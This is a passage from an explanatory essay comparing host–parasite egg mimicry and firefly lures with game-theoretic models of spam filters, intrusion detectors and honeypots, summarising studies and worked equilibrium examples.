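A drongo, though, only needs to know whether an egg looks like her own, not whether it looks more like a typical cuckoo's or a typical drongo's. To test how well drongos do this, the researchers replaced one egg in each of 114 nests with another drongo's egg and watched for up to four days. They chose similar-looking eggs where they could, because the birds would have rejected nearly all randomly chosen ones, leaving too few acceptances to analyse. The drongos still rejected 76 of the foreign eggs. In six nests they threw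 out an egg of their own, and in two of those six they threw out the foreign egg as well.

No single feature explained the rejections well. The best predictor was the total difference between the cuckoo's egg and the host's across five measures of pattern, so a large difference in any of them could expose the cuckoo's egg. This makes sense when the mimicry is good on average, because spot size may distinguish the eggs in one nest but not in the next, where the host's spots happen to be the same size.

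The researchers used this relationship to predict how often drongos would reject real cuckoo eggs. They paired a random cuckoo egg with a random drongo egg 1,000 times, and the predicted rejection rate was 93.7%. When they assumed that every cuckoo laid the average cuckoo egg and every drongo laid the average drongo egg, the predicted rate fell to 35.9%. The variety among drongo eggs seems to account for most of the drongos' success at rejecting cuckoo eggs.

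The 93.7% rejection rate for cuckoo eggs is a prediction rather than an observed rate, based on 28 cuckoo eggs and a rule that explained about 30% of the variation in drongos' decisions. Lund and colleagues consider the gap between the two predictions more reliable than either number. However, they calculated the gap as if drongos with identical eggs would keep the same rejection rule, and those drongos might evolve a stricter one.

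If the prediction is roughly right, a female African cuckoo produces only one fledgling every four years. Lund and colleagues assume that she lays 20 eggs a year. Drongos would accept 1.26 of them on average, and only a fifth of drongo nests survive to fledging. A common cuckoo laying as many eggs would produce about five fledglings a year. Yet African cuckoos remain fairly common. They may live long enough to offset their low breeding rate, or the Zambian site may be unusually well defended, with its cuckoo population depending on arrivals from places where drongos reject fewer eggs.

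### Distinct or consistent, but seldom both

In theory, the best egg signature is both distinctive and consistent. Caves and colleagues tested whether real hosts combine the two by measuring colour and pattern in ten ways across 806 clutches from 25 species of African warblers and weavers. A species scored high on consistency if eggs within a clutch were alike.

They split distinctiveness into two kinds. *Absolute* distinctiveness is how much each feature varies, such as how far spot size ranges from one female to another. *Combinatorial* distinctiveness depends on how unpredictably the features combine. If large spots always came with a blue background, a parasite that got one right would get the other right too. If any spot size can come with any background, a modest range in each produces many different eggs.

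Species with parasites had higher combinatorial distinctiveness than species without, but were not clearly higher in absolute distinctiveness or consistency. Among parasitised species, those with more unpredictable combinations tended to have less consistent clutches, while unparasitised species showed no such relationship. Caves and colleagues suggest that unpredictable combinations and consistent clutches are alternative defences. A host whose eggs rarely resemble the parasite's gains little from a more uniform clutch, and a host with a very uniform clutch can already spot a fairly good copy.

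The tawny-flanked prinia lays eggs in many colours and patterns, whereas the red-faced cisticola lays only turquoise eggs with blotches or fine dots. Both species' eggs combine features unpredictably and are rather inconsistent within a clutch, and in experiments the two species reject foreign eggs equally well.

The evidence that parasites cause a trade-off is not strong. The difference between parasitised and unparasitised species was only just significant (P = 0.05), and it disappeared when the researchers left out two unusual species or counted species with parasites elsewhere in Africa as parasitised. There was also a trade-off between consistency and absolute distinctiveness in all species, parasitised or not. This may reflect how birds make eggshells, since a process that colours eggs unpredictably enough to make them differ between females may not colour every egg in a clutch the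 same way.

### Thresholds that change with experience

An egg's signature helps a host only if she can recognise her own eggs. In *Naïve hosts of avian brood parasites accept foreign eggs*, Moskát, Bán and Hauber (2014) found that great reed warblers breeding for the first time tended to accept foreign eggs, while older birds refined their judgement as they laid.

Some hosts seem to know only what their species' eggs look like in general. For *How Do Oriental Reed Warblers Recognize Cuckoo Eggs?*, Yan, Wang and Liang (2025) put foreign eggs into the nests of Oriental reed warblers in north-eastern China. Before laying any eggs of their own, the warblers rejected 10 of 12 poor copies (budgerigar eggs painted with black spots), so they were probably comparing them with a memory or an inborn template. But they accepted all 30 eggs from other females of their own species, though Yan and colleagues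 point out that they may have noticed the difference and found rejection too risky. A cuckoo that laid a very good copy of an ordinary warbler egg would presumably get past most of them, whereas drongos would catch it in most nests.

Hosts can also change their threshold within one breeding attempt. A foreign egg in the nest is evidence that parasites are nearby, which raises p, so the host should tolerate less difference between eggs afterwards. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cuckoo Hosts Fine‐Tune Their Egg Rejection After Experiencing a Parasitism Event*, tested this on grey bushchats, which lay blue eggs and are common cuckoo hosts in Yunnan, China. The bushchats rejected 14 of 15 white finch eggs but only 1 of 18 blue artificial eggs. Another 11 birds were offered a blue egg after they had rejected a white one, and six of them rejected the blue egg too.

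In that experiment, the second egg arrived later in incubation, so the birds may have become stricter only because they had more time to study their own clutch. *Host learning selects for the coevolution of greater egg mimicry* (Xu, Servedio and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem in an experiment on American robins, which are hosts of the brown-headed cowbird. The researchers gave every robin an artificial egg, painted like either a cowbird's or a robin's own. A day later they removed it if it was still there and added a deep blue egg. Robins that had received the cowbird-like egg rejected the blue one in 18 of 23 nests, compared with 9 of 20 for those that had received the robin-like egg. The timing was the same for both groups, so the first egg is the more likely cause of the difference.

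Xu and colleagues built a mathematical model of the arms race in which such learning speeds up the evolution of stricter hosts over many generations. One might expect it to slow that evolution, since a bird that can tighten her threshold after a bad experience has less need to be born strict.

In the model, each host breeds twice. She compares the largest egg in her nest with the second largest and may discard the largest. Size stands in for any visible feature. The bigger the difference, the more likely she is to discard the egg, and her threshold b is the difference at which she does so half the time. If she discards an egg, her threshold for the second clutch falls by ε times the difference she saw, so ε measures how strongly she learns. Her offspring inherit her original threshold, not the learned one. The inherited threshold and the eggs of both species then evolve together.

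Cowbird eggs start out larger than the host's. As ε increases from a low value, experienced hosts discard more odd eggs, which puts more pressure on cowbirds to lay eggs of the host's size. Hosts also do better if they are born with a lower threshold. Mimicry therefore becomes closer and hosts become stricter, as long as cowbirds lay in no more than about a fifth of the nests. With much heavier parasitism or very strong learning, cowbird eggs become smaller than the host's, so hosts that discard the largest egg tend to throw out their own. Under very strong learning, the inherited thresholds also start to loosen again.

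This overshoot depends on the assumption that hosts suspect only unusually *large* eggs. Xu and colleagues expect cowbird eggs would stay close to the host's if hosts rejected any unusual egg. Signatures are also outside the model's main question, because the model treats a host species' eggs as varying around one average egg.

### How the arms race runs

Davies describes several stages that the contest between the common cuckoo and its hosts can pass through. At first, hosts accept any egg and cuckoo eggs don't match theirs. Parasitism then favours hosts that reject strange eggs, which in turn favours cuckoos whose eggs are better copies. Once the copies are good, hosts may do best to accept them if parasitism is rare and mistaken rejections are harmful, as for many British reed warblers. Alternatively, the cuckoos may switch to a new host that still accepts any egg. Drongos have responded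 in another way, by evolving more varied eggs, which are harder to copy.

Biologists infer most of this from birds alive today. Species that nest in holes or feed their chicks on seeds are ones cuckoos cannot use, and they rarely reject odd eggs. This suggests that rejection evolved in response to cuckoos. Cuckoos also tend to lay eggs that closely match those of hosts that reject poor matches. The dunnock, a small British bird with plain blue eggs, accepts any egg, and the cuckoos that use it lay spotted brown ones.

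Competition between cuckoos, as well as rejection by hosts, may favour good copies. Two cuckoos sometimes lay in the same nest, and the second would gain by removing the first one's egg, so an egg that blends in may be more likely to survive. This could explain why an Australian cuckoo lays close copies even though researchers there found no sign that hosts reject poor ones. Competition probably matters less than host rejection for cuckoos that lay in reed warblers' nests. On the Cambridge researchers' site, a second cuckoo visited 14% of parasitised nests, while warblers rejected poor copies in 69% of nests.

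It is also hard to tell which stage a host has reached. Dunnocks may accept brown eggs because they have only recently begun to evolve a defence, or because rejecting eggs would do them more harm than good. Lund and colleagues suggest that drongos are at a later stage than the common cuckoo's hosts, perhaps because Africa escaped widespread glaciation, which gave drongos and their cuckoos longer to evolve together. But there is no record of what drongo eggs looked like before the cuckoos came. Distinctive eggs may even have evolved as a defence against other members of the host's own species, since birds sometimes lay in their neighbours' nests.

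However, researchers have seen a defence weaken at Wicken Fen, near Cambridge. Parasitism of reed warblers there fell from 22% of nests in 1985 to between 2% and 6% in 1995–1997. Over the same period, the share of nests in which warblers rejected poorly matched artificial eggs fell from 75% to 25%. Davies reports that the change in rejection was too quick to be genetic, so individual warblers were probably adjusting to the lower risk. In a University of Cambridge account of his later work there with Thorogood, Davies said the warblers were still much less likely to eject an egg than in the 1980s.

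The warblers may still be able to recognise a foreign egg but have lost the inclination to reject it. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Model eggs fail to detect egg recognition in host populations*, found signs of this in the plain prinia, which common cuckoos parasitise in mainland China but not on Taiwan. Birds in both places rejected about 71% of real eggs from a related species. Earlier tests with white artificial eggs had found 64% rejection on the mainland but only 5% on Taiwan. The Taiwanese birds could evidently see that a white egg was foreign, since they rejected 77% of real white eggs of about the same size. The artificial eggs were solid and 40% heavier than a prinia's egg, and birds that face no cuckoos may not find it worth the effort to remove them.

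The signatures can also weaken. Caves and colleagues cite studies of host birds that people introduced to places without their parasites. Over 100 to 200 years, different females' eggs became more alike, and eggs within a clutch became more varied. Nobody followed the eggs through those years, so the evidence is a comparison of birds living today with what their ancestors presumably laid. But the known dates of introduction limit how long the change could have taken.

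## Spam and intrusion filters: computing the equilibrium

A host species evolves its mixture of egg types over many generations. The designer of a mail filter can't wait that long, but can try to calculate where the contest with spammers will settle and start from there. To do this, the designer specifies what each side gains and loses, then finds the Nash equilibrium.

### Why one round of adaptation is not enough

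In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues took a first step by letting each side adapt once. They started from a naive Bayes filter, which scores each word by the logarithm of its likelihood ratio and adds the scores as if words occurred independently.

A spammer who knows the scores can add innocent words until the total falls below the threshold. In the simplest version of the game, each added word reduces the spammer's payoff by 1 and a delivered spam increases it by 20, so the spammer can add up to 20 words without a net loss, starting with the most innocent. For each incoming message, the adapted filter finds the original spams that the spammer would have turned into that message and adds up how common they are. Messages that fall just under the old threshold because of a few very innocent words now look suspicious.

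Dalvi and colleagues tested this on the collection that Androutsopoulos and colleagues had used, with 481 spam messages and 2,412 good ones. In these results, blocking a good message counts as ten times worse than missing a spam:

| Filter and attack | Spam missed | Good mail blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Original filter, unaltered spam | 94 | 2 |
| Original filter, innocent words added | 481 | 2 |
| Adapted filter, innocent words added | 93 | 0 |
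| Original filter, words replaced by synonyms | 408 | 2 |
| Adapted filter, words replaced by synonyms | 164 | 1 |

The adapted filter seems to undo the damage, at least when the spammer can only add words. But it is designed for a spammer who is still attacking the original filter and who disguises obvious spam whenever possible. It therefore lets undisguised obvious spam through, which is also why it blocks less good mail. A spammer who noticed this could stop adding words. Because the spammer would gain by changing strategy while the filter stayed the same, this pair of strategies is not a Nash equilibrium.

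Dalvi and colleagues also simulated further rounds, in which the spammer kept learning a naive Bayes copy of the latest filter. The filter's performance kept alternating between two levels. Words that spammers used as camouflage in one round became common in spam, so the filter stopped treating them as signs of legitimate mail. Spammers then dropped those words, and a round later the filter treated them as signs of legitimate mail again. The attachment-and-link game described earlier cycles in the same way when both sides use fixed choices, and the solution there was to randomise.

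Dalvi and colleagues did not try to compute an equilibrium of the general game, because it has too many strategies. Twenty yes-or-no features give about a million possible messages. A classifier can block or pass each of them, so there are 2 to the power of about a million possible classifiers.

### The game and its two conditions

Dritsoula and colleagues found a version of the game that is simple enough to solve. A visitor to a computer system is an attacker with probability p and a normal user otherwise. The defender observes the visitor's behavior v, such as the number of times it accesses a certain server. Normal users choose v at random with probabilities P_N(v), which both sides know. An attacker chooses v for profit and earns a reward R(v). If the defender flags the visit, the attacker keeps the reward but loses c_d, for a payoff of R(v) − c_d. This loss can represent the future attacks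 that detection prevents.

The defender chooses which actions to flag. Whatever the attacker gains, the defender loses, so catching an attacker is worth c_d to the defender. Each false alarm costs C_FA. If π(v) is the probability that the defender flags action v, the defender's expected loss per visitor is

p · [R(v) − c_d · π(v)] + (1 − p) · C_FA · Σ P_N(u) · π(u)

where v is the attacker's action and the sum runs over all actions u. Dritsoula and colleagues divide everything by p, which changes the units but not the best strategies.

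As in the attachment-and-link game, both sides usually have to randomise, and an equilibrium in which they do so must meet two conditions.

The first comes from the attacker. On average, action v earns R(v) − c_d · π(v). An attacker who uses several actions must earn the same from each, or it would pay to drop the worse ones. Calling this common payoff K gives

π(v) = (R(v) − K) / c_d

for every action that attackers use. More rewarding actions therefore carry a higher risk of detection, and the extra risk exactly cancels the extra reward. Attackers never use an action whose reward is below K, because it would earn them too little even if it were perfectly safe.

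The second condition comes from the defender. Let a(v) be the probability that an attacker chooses v. Flagging v brings in p · a(v) · c_d on average from attackers and costs (1 − p) · P_N(v) · C_FA in false alarms. If one of these is larger, the defender should always flag v or never flag it. The defender has a reason to randomise only when they are equal, which means that

a(v) = P_N(v) · (1 − p) · C_FA / (p · c_d)

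Wherever the defender randomises, the attacker chooses actions with probabilities proportional to those of normal users. The attacker imitates normal traffic, but only among high-reward actions.

Dividing by P_N(v) turns the second condition into the familiar threshold rule, with the likelihood ratio a(v) / P_N(v) on the left and c_d as the loss from a miss. But here, attackers have adjusted their behaviour until the ratio equals the threshold, so the defender can no longer decide from v whether to flag it.

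### A worked example

Suppose there are three actions, A, B and C. One visitor in five is an attacker (p = 0.2), an attacker loses 4 when detected, and the defender loses 2 for each false alarm. The multiplier in the second condition is (0.8 × 2) / (0.2 × 4) = 2, so attackers should use an action twice as often as normal users do wherever the defender randomises.

| Action | Reward to attacker | Normal users | Attackers | Chance of a flag |
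|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 60% | 20% | 0% |
| B | 2 | 30% | 60% | 25% |
| C | 3 | 10% | 20% | 50% |

We fill in the attackers' column starting with the highest reward. Doubling the normal share gives 20% for C and 60% for B. That leaves 20% for A, less than the 120% that doubling would require. Attacks of type A are too rare among normal visits to be worth flagging, so A is safe. Because A is safe and has a reward of 1, K = 1, and the first condition gives flag rates of (2 − 1)/4 for B and (3 − 1)/4 for C.

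The defender loses 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 per visitor to attacks. False alarms add 0.8 × 2 × (0.3 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.2, for a total of 0.4.

No fixed rule does as well once attackers have learned it. If the defender always flags C and nothing else, attackers switch to B and earn 2, and the loss is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.56. Flagging nothing loses 0.6, and flagging both B and C loses 0.84. The other five possible rules are worse. Under a fixed rule, attackers can always choose the most rewarding action that isn't flagged, and flagging that action means flagging every normal user who takes it. A random rule can make B risky enough to deter attackers while stopping only a quarter of the normal users who choose it.

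The defender can carry out this strategy with one random draw per visitor, flagging nothing half the time, only C a quarter of the time, and both B and C a quarter of the time. Each of these rules flags the actions whose reward to the attacker exceeds some threshold. Dritsoula and colleagues prove that the defender never needs more than a mixture of such rules, because the payoffs depend on the defender's strategy only through π(v), π(v) never falls as the reward rises, and a mixture of thresholds can produce any such pattern. With n possible actions, this reduces the number of rules to consider from 2ⁿ to n + 1. The score should therefore measure how much the attacker would gain from what the visitor did, whereas a standard classifier learns a boundary from past data.

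In a larger example from the same work, visitors can access a valuable server up to 100 times, and normal users do so 20 times on average. An attacker gains 1 from each access and loses 120 if detected. The two conditions imply that attackers never make fewer than 23 accesses, and that above that point they copy the upper end of normal behaviour. The defender's chance of flagging a visitor rises by 1/120 with each access beyond 23. Hardly any normal user makes 100 accesses, yet a visitor who does still gets through 36% of the time, because a 64% risk of detection is enough to make 100 accesses no more profitable than 23.

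Randomising loses its value when the penalty for detection is small relative to the attacker's reward. As Dritsoula and colleagues raised the reward per access while keeping c_d fixed, attackers increasingly concentrated on the heaviest attacks. In the extreme case, they always attacked at full strength, even though the defender caught them every time.

### How much the assumptions matter

The defender has to know what each attack is worth to attackers. Suppose C is worth 4, but the defender still believes it is worth 3 and flags it half the time. All attackers then switch to C and earn 4 − 4 × 0.5 = 2, and the defender's loss rises to 0.6. A defender who knew the true reward would flag C 75% of the time and lose 0.44. A defender who always flagged C would lose 0.56, so a randomised rule based on wrong rewards can be worse than a fixed one.

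Errors about normal traffic do less harm in this example. The flag rates depend on rewards and on c_d, and P_N affects them only by determining how far down the list of rewards the attackers go. The defender's best rule stays the same as long as B and C together make up less than half of normal traffic. The rule also stays the same for any false-alarm cost from 2 to just under 2.5, but at a cost of 3 attackers abandon A, the defender stops flagging B, and the attackers' average payoff rises from 1 to 2. In simulations by Dritsoula and colleagues, the attackers' payoff also stayed level over a range of false-alarm costs and then rose suddenly.

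The defender's equilibrium strategy protects against attackers even if they don't calculate anything, because it minimises the worst loss that any attacker could cause. In the three-action example, the loss is 0.4 whatever attackers do, since every action earns them the same. But the defender can't take advantage of attackers' mistakes. If all attackers ran a script that always chose C, a defender who always flagged C would come out ahead by 0.04 per visitor. Dritsoula and colleagues suggest first finding the attackers who follow a consistent pattern, then using the randomised rule on the rest.

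As before, attackers may know the odds of each threshold but not which one is drawn. If the defender drew one threshold each morning and kept it all day, attackers would have time to discover it with test visits. If they always succeeded, they would choose the best reply to it each day, and the average loss would be 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.56 + 0.25 × 0.84 = 0.65, which is worse than committing openly to the best fixed rule. The defender therefore needs to draw a new threshold for each visitor. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek had already criticised Dalvi and colleagues for assuming that the attacker knows the classifier perfectly, and studied how an attacker could learn about it.

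Secrecy about which features the defender uses can also matter. In another simulation by Dritsoula and colleagues, the defender first counted only visits to the valuable server, then also measured how many of a visitor's connection attempts failed, because many failures are often a sign of someone scanning a network for weaknesses. The second feature helped the defender most while attackers were unaware of it. Once both sides knew about it and had adjusted, the defender was still better off than with one feature, but had lost much of the benefit. Someone deciding whether to pay for a new sensor should therefore judge it by how well it works after attackers have found out about it.

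### Attackers with unknown aims

The assumption that an attacker keeps the reward after detection suits a malicious app that has already stolen data by the time the store removes it. Dritsoula and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't suit a mail filter, because nobody reads a blocked spam message and the spammer earns nothing from it.

Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, allow any gain from an undetected attack and any loss from a detected one, which changes the attacker's equilibrium strategy. Suppose blocked spam earns the spammer nothing and brings no further penalty. Flagging v then saves the defender R(v) instead of the constant c_d, so the attacker's probabilities become proportional to P_N(v) / R(v). The attacker still favours actions that are common in normal traffic, but now also favours less rewarding ones.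 In the three-action example, attackers would give up A and choose B 73% of the time and C 27% of the time, while the defender would flag C one time in three and never flag A or B. Randomising would still reduce the defender's loss, to about 0.45 from 0.56 under the best fixed rule.

Roussillon and Loiseau also drop the assumption that the defender knows what the attacker wants. There may be several types of attacker, such as skilled and unskilled fraudsters, and the defender knows only how likely each type is. To limit one type to an average gain of G, the defender must flag each action with at least a certain probability, which follows from that type's gains and losses. With several types, the defender uses the highest of these probabilities for each action. The strategy then depends on only one number G per type, which keeps the problem manageable even with millions of possible actions.

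Because there are so few numbers to find, the defender can fit them to labelled examples without first estimating P_N. Roussillon and Loiseau prove that the error from this training doesn't grow with the number of possible inputs. They illustrate the method with simulated games, including one with distributions from a public dataset of credit card fraud. The defender still needs to know the most each type of attacker could gain if undetected and the smallest gain the defender could hold them to. For a bank, these limits may be easier to estimate than the value of every possible fraud.

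### Limiting false alarms instead of pricing them

All these games need a penalty for each false alarm and a value for p. Someone who can't supply them can use a Neyman–Pearson detector, which catches as many harmful inputs as possible while keeping the false-alarm rate within a chosen cap, say 5%. The best rule again compares the likelihood ratio with a threshold, which now depends on the cap.

Hu, Chen and Zhu (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Neyman-Pearson Detection to Combat Strategic Evasion*, study an attacker who alters messages before they reach such a detector. Their model penalizes the attacker in proportion to the distortion's relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. A parameter λ sets the size of the penalty.

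Their passive detector doesn't know that anyone is altering the messages. The attacker's best plan is to make every harmful message that the detector would flag less likely by the same factor, e^(−1/λ), and to send more of the messages that it would pass. If the detector would have caught a share D of untouched harmful messages, it now catches

D · e^(−1/λ) / (D · e^(−1/λ) + 1 − D)

A detector that used to catch 90% catches 77% when λ is 1 and 6% when λ is 0.2. If distortion carries no penalty, the detector catches none.

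Their proactive detector allows for the alterations when it interprets a message, so the contest becomes a signalling game, in which a sender knows something the receiver has to infer. The attacker responds by blending the normal and abnormal distributions over a middle range of messages, so that the likelihood ratio equals the detector's threshold throughout that range. Attackers in the game of Dritsoula and colleagues end up doing the same, although the payoffs and rules are different.

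Hu and colleagues applied both detectors to 25,193 connection records from a simulated US Air Force network, 11,743 of which were intrusions. The detectors used one yes-or-no feature, whether a log-in failed, which was true of about 97% of intrusions and 29% of normal connections. At the same false-alarm rate, the proactive detector caught more intrusions than the passive one, though fewer than a detector facing no attacker. This is weak evidence about real networks because the records came from a 1998 research programme, the detectors used only one feature, and Hu and colleagues calculated the attacker's behaviour from their theory.

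### More observations, and when they stop helping

Both the passive and the proactive detector approached perfect accuracy when given several messages from the same user. Thirty failed log-ins in a row are much stronger evidence of an attack than one. A detector will eventually catch an attacker who has to keep acting and can't make every action look normal.

Yasodharan and Loiseau, in *Nonzero-sum Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Games*, worked out how quickly this happens. In their game, a normal user draws n observations at random from a known distribution. An attacker picks a different distribution from a limited set and draws the n observations from that. Some choices carry a larger penalty for the attacker than others. The attacker wants to maximise the chance of a miss minus this penalty, and the defender wants to minimise a weighted sum of misses and false alarms.

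They prove that, under certain conditions, the defender's error at equilibrium shrinks exponentially as n grows, at the same rate as if the attacker had used the lowest-cost distribution available. With enough observations, the defender will almost certainly catch the attacker whichever distribution it picks, so a better disguise isn't worth the extra cost.

In one example, normal users produce a 1 half the time and a 0 otherwise. The attacker can choose any frequency of 1s between 70% and 90%, and 80% takes the least effort. With n observations, the error then shrinks roughly like e^(−0.054n), so 100 observations reduce it by a factor of about 200. This result depends on all of the attacker's options being above about 66%. An observed frequency below that is better explained by a normal user than by an attacker at 80%.

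The condition fails in a second example, where the attacker can choose anything from 60% to 90%, and 90% takes the least effort. The dividing line between 50% and 90% is at about 73%, so some of the available disguises fall on the normal side. If the attacker still used the least-effort distribution, the error would shrink at a rate of 0.111. In the simulation the rate was about 0.032, because a closer imitation was worth the extra effort to the attacker. The defender would therefore need about three and a half times as many observations to reach the same accuracy. The error still goes to zero, but only because the attacker cannot copy normal behaviour exactly.

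*Detection Games Under Fully Active Adversaries* (Tondi, Merhav and Barni, 2018) examines when an attacker can disguise one source of data as another so well that more observations stop helping the detector. The attacker receives a sequence produced by one of two sources and may change it up to a fixed limit, rather than choosing a distribution. The attacker may also alter sequences from both sources. For example, someone might remove the traces that a camera leaves in its photographs and add them to photographs from a different camera. In network security, an attacker might hide an intrusion and flood the detector with harmless traffic that sets off alarms.

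Sequences of 0s and 1s illustrate the limit. Suppose the first source produces 1s half the time and the second 80% of the time. An attacker who can change slightly more than 30% of the symbols from the second source can make its output look exactly like that of the first. If the attacker can alter both, changing slightly more than 15% of each is enough, because both can then contain 65% 1s. Below these limits, a detector can tell the two sources apart if the sequence is long enough, but above them no amount of data or choice of threshold will separate them.

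Tondi and colleagues also prove that, for long sequences, one way of distorting the data is best for the attacker whatever the defender does and whatever the probabilities of the two sources. The proof covers detectors that use only how often each symbol occurs. Against such an attacker, the defender gains nothing by keeping the detection rule secret or randomising it when sequences are long. The defender does better to measure something the attacker can't change as much.

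## False lures and false alarms: fireflies, drongos and decoy text in malware

Some deceivers use feints, which benefit them only if the receiver acts, whereas a spammer wants the mail filter to do nothing. A female firefly that answers the courtship flash of a male of another species needs him to fly to her. A bird that gives a false alarm call needs its neighbours to flee and leave their food behind. At least 52 bird species draw predators away from their nests by pretending to have a broken wing, according to *A framework for understanding post-detection deception in predator–prey interactions*.

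A male firefly that approaches a predator has missed a threat, and a bird that flees when there is no threat has acted on a false alarm. Neither can stop responding to these signals, because the firefly needs a mate and the bird needs warning of real hawks.

### Fireflies that answer the wrong males

Male fireflies flash as they fly, and a female answers with her own light if she is ready to mate. Females of several species in the genus *Photuris* also answer males of other species, then try to eat those that come. The meal also supplies defensive poisons that *Photuris* cannot make. In aggressive mimicry like this, a predator copies something its prey wants. Bolas spiders also use it, luring male moths with an imitation of a female moth's pheromone.

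*Deceptive Seduction by Femme Fatale Fireflies and Its Avoidance by Males* (Maquitico, Coronado and colleagues, 2024) reports how often the lure works in a forest in central Mexico. The prey there is *Photinus palaciosi*, a synchronous species, whose males flash in unison. Over about three weeks in 2023, researchers made 92 observations of hunting females, each of one female until she left or stopped answering males.

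In 83 of the 92 observations, the female exchanged signals with at least one male. Females that had more exchanges drew more males to within 5 centimetres, the usual distance for an attack. But only nine observations (9.8%) ended in a capture, and the risk to each male was lower still because females generally attracted several. Earlier fieldwork on another *Photuris* species found that capture rates varied widely among four prey species, at 4%, 9%, 20% and 54%.

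The females seem to have been hungry enough, since 15 of 16 attacked when researchers confined them with males. The males' behaviour may better explain the low rate. They often hovered less than a metre away for several minutes, exchanging flashes without coming closer. After landing, they tended to walk slowly towards the female. If she moved in, they suddenly dropped several centimetres, and she did not follow. Males approach females of their own species faster and more directly, according to the researchers' personal observations. The researchers did not test whether hesitant males survive more often.

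The females may have countermeasures. They are much larger than the females they imitate, and they press their lanterns against the leaf, which could hide their size. They usually turn the light off before attacking. All nine captures came on a female's first attack of the night, although some females attacked up to six times. Some females may be better hunters, but the researchers could not tell because they had not marked individuals. The researchers probably also missed some successful hunts early in the evening, since they found four other females already eating.

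### What an answer tells the male

In signalling-game terms, the female is the sender, and only she knows whether her type is mate or predator. Her signal is the answering glow. The male, as receiver, forms a belief about her type, which is the probability that she is a predator given what he has seen. He then approaches or leaves.

Suppose that mating is worth 1 to him, being eaten costs 5, and every approach to a predator is fatal. If a fraction q of answers are false, approaching pays on average when

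(1 − q) × 1 > q × 5

The male should therefore approach while fewer than 1 in 6 answers come from predators. If he could escape at the last moment in nine out of ten approaches to a predator, his average loss would fall from 5 to 0.5, and he should approach while fewer than 2 in 3 answers come from predators.

Game theorists sort the equilibria of such games by how much the signal reveals. In a separating equilibrium, each type sends a different signal, so the receiver learns the type for certain. Among the fireflies, this equilibrium can't last if a predator can copy a mate's answer and gains by doing so. In a pooling equilibrium, every type sends the same signal, so the signal doesn't change the receiver's belief. If predators make up less than a sixth of the females, all the predators can answer every time and males will still do best to approach.

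In a partly separating equilibrium, the types send the signal at different rates, so it shifts the receiver's belief without settling the matter. Suppose that half of the perched females are predators. If all of them answered, half the answers would be false and males should stay away, which would leave the predators with nothing to eat. But if real mates always answer and predators answer only one male in five, the share of false answers is

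(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 1/6

An answer now raises the male's belief that he has found a mate from 1/2 to 5/6, and he does equally well by approaching or leaving. In equilibrium, he must approach at random, just often enough that a predator does as well by answering as by staying dark. Answering must therefore have some drawback for the predator, such as using energy.

### When a check is worth using

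Hovering and watching gives the male a second source of information. Suppose this check catches 80% of false answers and wrongly rejects 10% of true ones. Of the answers that pass, the true ones make up 0.9 × (1 − q) of all answers and the false ones 0.2 × q. Approaching after a clear check pays when

0.9 × (1 − q) × 1 > 0.2 × q × 5

This holds until about 47% of answers are false, compared with 17% without the check. The table gives the male's average payoff per answer, which is 0 if he never approaches.

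| False answers | Approach every answer | Approach only after a clear check |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| 10% | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| 30% | −0.80 | 0.33 |
| 50% | −2.00 | −0.05 |

The check helps most when deception is common but not overwhelming. When fewer than about 2.4% of answers are false, a warning is so much more likely to be a mistake about a real mate that the male does better to ignore it despite the danger. This is true even if the check takes no time or energy.

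### Why a rare enemy can keep fooling its prey

The same arithmetic applies to evolution. When 1% of answers are false, a male that obeys the check avoids an average loss of 0.04 per answer from predation but loses 0.099 in missed matings. Selection would therefore favour males that approach every answer, even though predators would still eat some of them.

Biologists call this the rare-enemy effect. Infrequent deception selects only weakly for a defence, because most prey seldom meet the deceiver, and a defence harms them whenever it makes them turn away from an honest signal. Selection on the predator is stronger, because her success depends on the lure every time she hunts this way. A rare predator may therefore keep her advantage even if every mistake kills the prey.

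The severity of the mistake has the opposite effect. Maquitico and colleagues explain the low capture rate by the life–dinner principle, which holds that selection acts more strongly on prey because prey that fail to escape lose their lives, while a predator that fails to catch them loses only a meal. The benefit of a defence to the male is the frequency of deception multiplied by the loss, so if the predator becomes ten times rarer, each deception must do about ten times more harm to select for the defence as strongly.

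It is unclear which effect dominates in Mexico. The predator population at the site is small, and researchers have found no other predator population living alongside this prey species, which suggests fairly weak selection on the species as a whole. The males' caution could have evolved in response to several dangers, including spiders, whose webs often catch them. Comparing courtship in forests with and without *Photuris* would help separate these explanations.

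### Senders who adjust to a lie detector

So far, the check has had no effect on how often predators lie. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2018) analyses senders who take the detector into account. Each sender is one of two types and claims to be one or the other. The detector sounds an alarm with probability β if the claim is false and with a lower probability α if it is true. The receiver sees the claim and any alarm, then guesses the sender's type. The choice of claim has no direct effect on the sender's payoff. The receiver wants to guess correctly, and both types of sender want the receiver to guess wrong.

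Pawlick and colleagues describe a network that contains honeypots, decoy computers set up to attract and study intruders. The owner can make both real machines and honeypots look busy or idle. An intruder wants to attack real machines and avoid honeypots, while the owner wants the reverse. They prove that this game has no separating equilibrium, in which a machine's appearance would always reveal what it was, because the owner would then gain by changing how the machines look.

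They also prove that the receiver should sometimes ignore the detector, as the male firefly should when false answers are very rare. In their example, the intruder's detector catches 90% of disguises and gives false alarms 30% of the time. If fewer than 19% of machines are honeypots, the intruder attacks every machine regardless of the detector. Between 19% and 67%, no pooling equilibrium exists. The owner disguises machines at random, and the intruder takes alarms into account. When 28% are honeypots, the owner makes about half the honeypots look busy and about 9% of the real machines look idle.

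They also compare "aggressive" detectors, which catch a larger share of lies than the share of true claims they let through, with "conservative" ones, which do the opposite. They prove that if correct guesses about the two types are equally valuable, and base rates are not so extreme that several equilibria exist, claims are honest at least half the time with an aggressive detector and at most half the time with a conservative one.

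The firefly's check catches 80% of lies and lets through 90% of true answers, so it is conservative. In the range where the receiver uses such a detector, the share of honest claims in Pawlick and colleagues' game is

½ × (1 − (β − α) / (2 − α − β)) = ½ × (1 − 0.7 / 1.1) = 18%

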